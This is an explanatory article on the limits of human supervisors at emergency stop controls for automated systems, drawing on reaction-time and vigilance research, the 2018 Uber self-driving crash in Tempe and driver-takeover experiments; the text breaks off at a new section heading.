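# Human controllers at emergency switches for autonomous AI: the limits of split-second oversight

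## What a person at an emergency switch has to do, and how long it takes

An emergency switch, also called a kill switch or stop button, is any control that lets a person halt a running system or remove its ability to act. On a factory robot it is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button, in a self-driving test car it is the brake pedal, and for a computer program it may be a typed command. Autonomous systems carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Companies and armed forces run many of them on the condition that a trained person, the supervisor, watches them and uses the switch when something goes wrong.

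A person at an emergency switch has to monitor the AI and intervene when necessary. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. They argue that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

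Supervisors work under one of two arrangements. A supervisor *in the loop* must approve an action before the machine takes it, while a supervisor *on the loop* can stop a machine that otherwise acts on its own. The arrangements differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor of a payment program is away, a program that needs approval delays the payment, usually with no worse result, but a program that pays unless someone objects sends the money. Waiting can also do harm, since a crew that must approve each shot at an incoming missile may fire too late. For every second that a supervisor on the loop is inattentive or unsure, the machine continues what it is already doing.

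Pressing the switch also has to leave the system in a safe state, meaning it can stay halted without causing further harm. A robot arm is normally in a safe state once its power is cut, but the crew of an airliner in flight has to stabilise it, which takes far longer than pressing a button. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) concluded in *Ironies of Automation* that equipment should shut down automatically where that is simple and cheap, and that the hard thinking should be saved for processes that can't simply be switched off.

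### The time budget

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, make time part of what control means: a person has control over an AI system when he or she can make informed choices early enough to influence it. They add that autonomous systems already operate faster than people react. Whether a particular supervisor can keep up is a matter of addition. The supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene and make the movement, and then the machine must come to a halt. The intervention succeeds if

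*time budget ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time the machine needs to halt*

The time budget runs from the first sign of danger a person could notice to the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. The four human terms make up the takeover time, which runs from the warning or visible failure to the person's first controlling action.

Suppose a robot arm 1 metre from a person starts to move towards them at 2 metres per second. It will reach them in 0.5 seconds. If the person needs 0.25 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to press the button, and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to halt, stopping it takes 0.75 seconds, which is 0.25 seconds too long. This calculation slightly overstates the problem because it treats the arm as moving at full speed until it stops. With steady braking, the arm covers 0.9 metres before the brakes engage and needs another 0.3 metres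 to stop, so it still hits the person at about 1.6 metres per second.

The halting time in this example is realistic, and the operator's alertness cannot shorten it. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 1200, a small industrial arm, lists 0.21 to 0.34 seconds for an emergency stop at full speed, reach and load, and 0.34 to 0.43 seconds for the gentler program stop.

Robot engineers were doing this arithmetic in the 1980s. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, added up the times for perception, decision and hand movement and compared the total with the time the arm needs to reach the person, its distance divided by its speed. Their model has two separate routes to injury. The person may respond too late, or may look at the dangerous movement and conclude that it is normal, in which case no response comes at all:

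*P(failed intervention) = P(late response) + P(wrong decision)*

Reaction-time experiments are relevant to the first term, and research on attention and trust is relevant mostly to the second, although distraction also slows people down.

It can be hard to say when the time budget starts to run. In a laboratory the clock starts when a lamp lights up, but in real traffic, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, there is often no clear-cut onset. Researchers instead model a driver's response as a gradual build-up of surprising evidence that something needs doing. For example, a pedestrian drifts towards the kerb, glances over a shoulder, then steps out. Automation can make the onset even later. Bainbridge observed that a controller which keeps correcting for a developing fault also hides it, so the trend shows only once it is beyond control. By then most of the time budget has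 gone without the supervisor noticing.

### How fast people respond

The fastest response psychologists measure is simple reaction time, the time a person takes to make one known response to one known signal. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after a correction for equipment delays. Age made little difference, about half a millisecond per year. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports no improvement when people repeated the same kind of test. So people need about a fifth of a second to respond even when they have a finger on the button, expect a target every second or two and have nothing else to do.

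Press times for real stop buttons are longer and, more importantly, vary widely. Helander and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm and the arm moved toward them instead. They hit the stop after 0.53 seconds on average, but a cautious designer also has to allow for slow responses, and the average plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds. A Japanese safety association recommended a speed limit of 14 centimetres per second when a person is teaching a robot its movements. At that speed, the arm travels about 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds, roughly the distance between the arm and the worker's face. At the 25 centimetres per second that the American and international standards allowed, it would travel about 35 centimetres. Helander and colleagues called the higher limit arbitrary.

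Their own pilot experiment gave quicker times, from 0.25 to 0.40 seconds. The nine men in it had practised and knew the arm would sometimes overshoot its target. They were slowest when the arm moved slowest, because a slow overshoot is harder to see. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, varied the conditions around the robot and measured how far it moved before somebody stopped it. It moved further when the person's other task was more demanding, when the light was poor, and when the movement began at the edge of the person's vision.

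The hand movement is short if the designer has put the button in the right place. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) timed it at 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on a hand-held robot controller, not counting the time to notice the fault. Large buttons on the front face were quickest. According to the human-factors website Visual Expert, the high arousal of an emergency speeds up gross movements and impairs fine ones. This makes a large button quicker to hit and a menu with small icons harder to use.

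Most supervisors have more than one possible response. They can brake, steer, switch to a backup or leave the machine alone. Hick's law describes what the choice costs. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, give its usual form for *n* equally likely alternatives:

*T = a + b × log₂(n)*

Here *T* is the reaction time, *a* is a constant for the task and *b* is the extra time for each doubling of the number of alternatives. In Hick's experiment, with lamps and keys, *b* was about 0.2 seconds. At that rate, choosing between two responses takes 0.2 seconds longer than making the only possible response, and choosing among eight takes 0.6 seconds longer.

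The slope is not fixed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which two months of practice cut it from 73 to 23 milliseconds per doubling of the alternatives, and another in which it almost vanished because people pressed whichever finger-rest was vibrating. Good layout and practice can therefore remove most of the delay that extra alternatives add, although practice does not shorten simple reaction time. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* (van 't Wout, 2017) separated the number of alternatives from how often and how recently each had come up. The effect of the number shrank by about two thirds, so much of the delay comes from having to respond to something rare that last happened a while ago, as in an emergency. The experiments covered minutes in a laboratory, and applying them to a fault that a supervisor last saw eight months ago is an extrapolation,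 but the longer gap seems unlikely to help.

Surprise lengthens the response further. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) distinguishes startle, a reflex that can close the eyes within 53 milliseconds, from surprise, which occurs when events don't match what a person expected. A surprised person stops what they are doing and has to build a new mental picture of the situation. The paper cites an experiment in which visual surprises lengthened reaction times by up to 0.7 seconds, three times as long as a simple reaction takes. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports that drivers take about 1.1 seconds on average to brake for an unexpected object. A driver who knows when and where the signal will come needs about 0.7 seconds. No single figure fits every surprise, because drivers also respond faster when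 the danger is close.

All of these people were already driving or looking at the robot. A supervisor who has let the machine do the work may first have to rebuild situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Bainbridge noticed that operators who controlled industrial plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller has no time to prepare like this and acts on minimal information. Understanding the situation can therefore take longer than all the other human steps combined, which is why experiments on drivers who take back control from a car measure times in seconds rather than tenths of a second.

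### Why watching is hard

These times all apply only if the supervisor notices the signal. Even in a short test by Woods and colleagues, where a target appeared every second or two for about four minutes, people missed about 3% of the targets. Real supervisors watch for hours, and the signal may never come.

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well people keep detecting rare signals, after the Royal Air Force found that radar operators were missing submarines late in their watch. He built a clock face with a single pointer that moved one step each second. At long, irregular intervals it jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key. Each session lasted two hours. People missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

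People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The searchers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

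Signal detection theory, which Helander and colleagues built into their robot model, shows why this is not just laziness. The watcher sees evidence of varying strength and has to set a threshold above which to press the button. The best threshold depends on how common danger is and on what each mistake costs. In the simplest case, where a correct decision earns nothing extra, the watcher should press when the evidence is more likely under "danger" than under "normal" by a factor of at least

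*β = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false stop / cost of a miss)*

where *p* is the probability of danger. As an illustration, take evidence that separates danger from normal running fairly well (three standard deviations apart) and let both mistakes cost the same. If danger is present half the time, β is 1 and the best possible watcher misses about 7% of the dangers. If danger is present once in a hundred times, β rises to 99, and the best possible watcher misses about half. Real people shift their threshold less than the theory recommends, as Helander and colleagues note, and in this setting that protects them.

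By the same formula, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the two factors cancel and β returns to 1. Emergency switches exist for situations in which a miss is far worse than that. But the watcher's threshold depends on how bad each error feels to the watcher. Helander and colleagues warned that people will hold back from pressing the button if restarting the robot brings a penalty or if there is pressure to keep the line moving. A manager who complains about each unnecessary stop therefore raises the miss rate.

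Bainbridge put the vigilance results at the centre of her argument about industrial plants, which anticipated most of the later debate. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The hardest of these remaining tasks is taking over when the automatic control fails. Skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner. The situation is also likely to be unusual and so require more skill than normal running does.

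Having a person monitor the computer is no easier to justify. If the computer took over because it decides faster and more accurately than a person, the supervisor cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth to argue that nobody, however motivated, can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that alarms have to do it. Her conclusion goes further than Mackworth's figures support, since his watchers still caught about three quarters of the signals in the second hour. But a supervisor who misses one dangerous failure in four is still a weak safeguard. Bainbridge also recognized that alarms do not remove the need for human monitoring, because someone has to notice when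 an alarm stops working.

She was also sceptical of the easy remedies. Making operators keep a log does not keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Staging extra failures to keep them alert teaches them to distrust the machine. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

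### Trust that fits the machine

How closely a supervisor watches a machine depends largely on how much he or she trusts it. In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. People over-trust a machine when they expect more than it can do, and under-trust it when they expect less.

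The last words of that definition, "in the situation at hand", matter most for a supervisor. If a car drives almost perfectly on dry motorways but poorly in low sun, its supervisor's trust in it should change with the conditions, even within one afternoon. A supervisor who relied on one overall opinion of the car, even one that was accurate on average, would be too relaxed in low sun.

*Humans and Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), describes what people do with misplaced trust. Over-trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on a machine where they should not, while under-trust leads to disuse, in which they ignore a working machine or switch it off. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Disuse also reduces safety, since a supervisor who keeps stopping a sound machine adds errors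 that the machine would not have made. Gaube and colleagues therefore ask for appropriate reliance, which means stepping in on faulty outputs and leaving good ones alone.

Over-trust causes harm in two ways. In automation complacency, the supervisor of a machine that has worked well so far checks it less often, or looks without taking much in. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it. A complacent supervisor has a phone in hand when the car fails to recognize the pedestrian. A biased supervisor sees the pedestrian but believes the screen, which shows that the car has classified the shape as a shadow. Stricter rules about phones may help the complacent supervisor but won't help the biased one.

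### How a better machine can have a worse supervisor

A machine that seldom fails gives its supervisor little reason to watch and little practice at stepping in. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out what this means for self-driving cars under test on public roads, where a person in the car guards against the software's mistakes. They treat the car and the person as one system. Its failures include

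*accident rate = rate of dangerous machine failures × share of those failures that the supervisor does not rescue*

The two factors are not independent. As the machine matures, they argue, it becomes harder for the supervisor to keep the combination safe. The numbers below are invented to show how the multiplication works.

| Dangerous machine failures | Supervisor misses | One accident per |
|---|---|---|
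| 1 per 1,000 hours | 20% | 5,000 hours |
| 1 per 2,000 hours | 60% | 3,333 hours |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 60% | 16,667 hours |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 20% | 50,000 hours |

Making the machine ten times more reliable would raise the interval between accidents from 5,000 hours to 50,000 if the supervisor still missed 20% of its failures. If misses rise to 60%, the interval reaches only 16,667 hours, a 3.3-fold gain. In the second row, the machine is twice as reliable and the supervisor again misses 60% of failures, so accidents become more frequent than before. A better machine makes the whole system safer only if its failures fall by a larger factor than the supervisor's misses rise. Misses cannot exceed 100%, so a supervisor who starts at 20% can get at most five times worse, and any improvement in the machine beyond fivefold is a net gain. Smaller improvements can reduce safety if they make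 the supervisor less attentive without preventing enough failures to compensate.

Supervisors' attention could easily slip as the machine becomes more reliable. A supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year with the first machine sees about two dangerous failures a year. With the machine that is ten times better, a supervisor sees about one every five years, so most would see none in any given year. From that experience, they would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the machine does not fail. How steeply misses rise in real test driving is an open question, and a developer would have to measure it for each vehicle and each group of drivers.

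Koopman and Osyk ask developers to show, before testing on public roads, that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that the supervisor manages failures adequately, and that a person can supervise the pattern of failures. The third requirement is the easiest to overlook, because engineers tend to fix the frequent and obvious faults first. The remaining failures may be fewer but harder to recognise, or may leave less time to respond. If a failure leaves less time than the fastest human response plus the time the machine takes to halt, even an attentive supervisor will act too late.

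## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a test driver and the last 1.2 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, whose job Uber called "vehicle operator", sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its timeline of the last ten seconds lets readers compare the time available with what a person could have done.

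### The operator's job

Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road and the software, and to take control in an emergency. She had to keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake pedal. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard.

To start automatic driving, an operator pulled up a red knob on the centre console and pressed a silver button behind it. Pushing the knob down returned the car to manual driving, as did braking, steering or accelerating. The knob was red like an emergency stop, but pushing it did not stop the car. Somebody had to brake, so the brake pedal was in effect the emergency switch.

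Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misread an object. An operator who saw the car behaving oddly therefore had to judge whether it would correct itself.

The car was a Volvo XC90, which came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not prioritize competing commands. Uber's software could brake, but within tighter limits. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

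### What the car recorded

Times in the table are seconds before impact unless marked otherwise.

| Time | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
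| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suspends braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Steers |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Brakes |

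The car slowed slightly before impact because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

Uber's automated driving system tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. One reason was that it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would keep to its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company trained them for it.

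The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It took 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency, then waited another second before sounding its first alert, 0.2 seconds before impact.

### The one-second pause

Uber called the wait *action suppression*. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. If the hazard remained, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

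The engineers added the delay because experimental software sometimes detects dangers that don't exist, and braking hard for each false alarm puts the people behind the car at risk. In the previous eighteen months, other drivers had rear-ended Uber's self-driving cars 25 times, although the NTSB did not report whether hard braking played a part. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable on technical grounds, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake hard when braking could only reduce the impact.

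The rule was also flawed because the pause began only if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision. A second later the car would be much closer and hardly slower, so that braking would be even less adequate unless the other road user had moved out of the way or the software had changed its estimate. When the pause began in Tempe, stopping short of Herzberg required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, which was above the software's limit but within the 9.0 that Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. When the pause ended, stopping in time required about 46, far more than the car could achieve.

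For that second the operator was the only protection, and the software did not alert her. Uber expected her to recognise the hazard herself, but she could not tell whether the car was about to brake or had just suspended braking. A warning sound at the start of the pause would have added little risk, since a needless sound, unlike needless braking, does not endanger the traffic behind. However, operators who hear many false alarms learn to ignore them.

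### What a person could do in 1.2 seconds

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. At the deceleration the police calculated (0.92 g, or 9.0 metres per second squared), its stopping distance was

*v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres*

Immediate full braking would therefore have stopped the car just short of the pedestrian. This estimate ignores the time the brakes take to reach full force. The car travelled almost 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so even that much delay would have used up the margin.

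People do not brake immediately. The next table shows what happens with different delays, using the recorded speeds and again ignoring brake build-up.

| Delay before full braking | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 m | Car stops in time |
| 0.5 s | 13 m | 24 mph |
| 0.7 s | 9 m | 30 mph |
| 1 s | 3.5 m | 36 mph |
| No braking before impact, as happened | – | 39 mph |

The 0.7-second row is for a driver who expects the signal. A driver who took 1.1 seconds, the average for an unexpected object, would have gained almost nothing here. Vasquez looked up about a second before impact and began steering just before the car hit Herzberg, so she responded about as fast as an average driver. The NTSB concluded that by then she could not have avoided the collision.

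The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even a simple reaction. About 19 minutes earlier, the software had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. Those three seconds, 15 times as long as she had before the impact, are a more realistic guide to how much warning she needed, although the earlier situation was not urgent and she might have reacted faster in an emergency.

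### Whether an attentive operator had time

An operator watching the road would not have needed the software to recognise the emergency. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still coming out of a bend under a motorway bridge, and the NTSB acknowledged that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg there. At 3.9 seconds, the car entered a straight stretch, with Herzberg about 74 metres ahead and stepping into the lane next to the car's. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see her and begin to respond, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

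The lower figure understates how long the operator had to respond. The NTSB subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. Full braking could therefore have begun as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact, so an operator who saw Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact would have had about 2.8 seconds to respond.

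Unlike an ordinary driver, though, a supervisor who sees someone in the road may first wait for the car to brake. If the car normally slowed for people at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it would not have needed to start braking until about 3.4 seconds before impact, and its failure to brake would have looked normal until then. That still leaves the operator about 2.3 seconds to react, twice the average response time to an unexpected object, so the NTSB's conclusion holds for an operator who was watching the road and ready to distrust the car.

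Tempe police went further and called the crash "entirely avoidable". According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), they found that an operator who was looking at the road could have stopped more than 42 feet (13 metres) short of Herzberg. Part of the dispute is over how visible she was. She was wearing a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. In the car's video she appears only about two seconds before impact, but the NTSB's investigators found the road considerably brighter than it looks in the video. Police reached the same conclusion in a lighting study obtained by the Phoenix New Times (2019). In a separate test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 194 metres away.

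In *Death By Uber Part 2*, the human-factors analyst Marc Green rejects the police conclusion. He calls the sight-distance test misguided and argues that the police misread the research on reaction times and wrongly applied data from ordinary drivers to someone supervising a self-driving car. His objection to the sight test has some merit, since an officer moving at walking speed and looking for a pedestrian will see one sooner than a driver at 44 mph. But this would change the result only if a driver could have seen Herzberg only from much less than 74 metres away. His objection about reaction times is stronger, because someone who has watched the car handle the same route well 72 times is likely to be slower and less attentive than someone who is driving.

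Vasquez was not watching the road while a person could still have prevented the crash, and the software left the emergency to her 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to stop the car. An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg despite the software. But the handover was silent, and even an attentive driver could not have reacted to it in time without having already seen the danger.

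Volvo's own safety systems could have helped. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and its brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In some of those 17, the car only had to slow down, which gave her time to walk clear. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than the 43 mph the pedestrian system was designed for. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a test track, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

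### Training, staffing and the unwatched video

The NTSB ruled out lack of experience or knowledge on Vasquez's part as a factor in the crash. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks. Trainees took classes and practised on a closed course with motorised dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers. According to Wired, trainers also programmed the cars to make mistakes and dropped recruits who did not respond properly. Those who passed a written test and a driving test then worked with a mentor on public roads. The training gave people practice in responding to failures they expected, but the crash happened on Vasquez's 73rd trip around the route in automatic mode, on a night when the car had prompted her to take over once in 39 minutes.

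When she began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The person behind the wheel called out obstacles and signs, and the person in the passenger seat checked on a laptop that the software had detected them. Reporting to a colleague made watching the road an active task. In the autumn of 2017, Uber moved the logging to the dashboard tablet and cut the crew to one. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars, and it told Wired that cost was not a factor. The remaining operator had nobody to talk to and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

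Some employees thought removing the second operator was a mistake. Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, told Wired that his colleagues were very uneasy about it. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, urged executives by email to bring the second operator back. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, later argued that the company itself had shown automation complacency, dropping the second operator because everything was going so well.

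Operators found it harder to stay off their phones when they worked alone. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. The cabin video showed that he had also kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. His case suggests that even honest operators cannot be relied on to notice their own lapses.

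Uber had a camera facing every operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that Uber could not supply records showing when it had checked operators' phone use. One manager told Wired that Uber did not want operators to feel spied on. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez.

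The video of the test driver's last trip shows that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. A manager who watched a few minutes of this recording would have seen that she often wasn't watching the road.

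Shorter glances were also dangerous, because at 44 mph an operator can fail by looking away for less than three seconds at the wrong moment. Wired reports that the test driver's downward glances averaged 2.56 seconds. If an average glance had begun just as the car entered the straight, she would have looked up about 1.3 seconds before impact, with about 0.2 seconds left to start braking. That is less than half the time a driver needs to respond even to an expected signal.

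### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people back in each car. When the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, a new cabin camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager. A chime after several seconds would come too late for a hazard like the one in Tempe, although it should discourage long glances. The lower speed helps more directly, since a car braking fully from 25 mph stops in about 7 metres.

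Within nine months of the crash, Uber and Volvo had removed the incompatibility between their systems. Uber changed the frequency of its radars, and the two companies agreed on which system would have priority over the brakes. Volvo's warning and emergency braking then stayed on during automatic driving.

Uber also rewrote the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed and accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber phased out action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false emergency braking, but the tests were all at 25 mph or less.

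Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking force could build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Without this change, removing the pause would have achieved little in Tempe. Under the old limit, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because its brakes would have been too slow to reach full force. Under the new limit, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

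### The prosecution of the operator

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not determine legal fault, but the criminal case also held the operator responsible.

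Uber reached a financial settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash. In March 2019, the prosecutor Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and asked police to investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded not guilty (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020).

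What Vasquez was looking at remains in dispute. Hulu records show that her personal phone was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to the dashboard tablet, but its data show no interaction at that time. In *Death By Uber 1*, Green reports her explanation that she was only listening to the show and was looking at another phone, which had the messaging app Uber used to contact operators. Her eyes were off the road either way, so the timing does not change, but the answer matters for blame because, on her account, she was distracted by her work for Uber.

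In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining how repeated uneventful laps erode attention and then naming the operator as the probable cause. The contradiction is only partial. Complacency can explain why attention drifts, but Vasquez knew about the phone rule and had been streaming a show on her phone since before the car reached the public road. Still, the NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber gave one person that task for hours at a time and seldom checked how she was doing it.

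In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The negligent homicide charge had carried a minimum of one year in prison. ABC15 reported that the plea agreement would reduce her offence to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation, which was due to end in July 2026.

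## Experiments on drivers who must take back control

Rafaela Vasquez took three seconds to respond to the earlier alert in Tempe, which is close to the average in experiments. Researchers have put thousands of people in driving simulators and, less often, real cars, let automation drive for a while, and measured what happens when it stops.

Most of these experiments concern two levels of the automation scale published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises by watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away and do something else, and the car issues a takeover request when the driver must take back control.

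### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the start of the dangerous event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it.

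To find out what lengthens a takeover, Zhang and colleagues compared groups within the same experiment that differed in one respect.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
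| Takeover request by sound, not just by sight | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, not the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request, where there was none | −0.58 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, sound and anticipation each come from five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers who have more time often check the mirrors or adjust the seat before they take the wheel, so a long takeover in a relaxed situation doesn't show that the driver was unable to respond faster. In the most urgent situations, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds. Some delay is unavoidable when drivers are holding a phone, because they have to put it down first. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms from the other task to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request to take over.

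A newer meta-analysis agrees only in part. Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 51 studies and also found that takeover requests shorten the response, by about 65%, and that people take longer when they have more time. However, they found that takeovers were shorter in heavy traffic, which they attribute to drivers being more alert, and 37% longer after urgent requests. The urgency result conflicts with their own finding about available time. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect of urgency with three methods, one of which compared conditions within single experiments, so their result is safer to rely on.

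Average takeover times also make drivers look better than they are. Crashes depend on the slowest responses, and conditions that raise the average takeover time also make the times vary more between drivers. Drivers who never reacted have no takeover time, so the averages exclude them.

### From the first touch to steady driving

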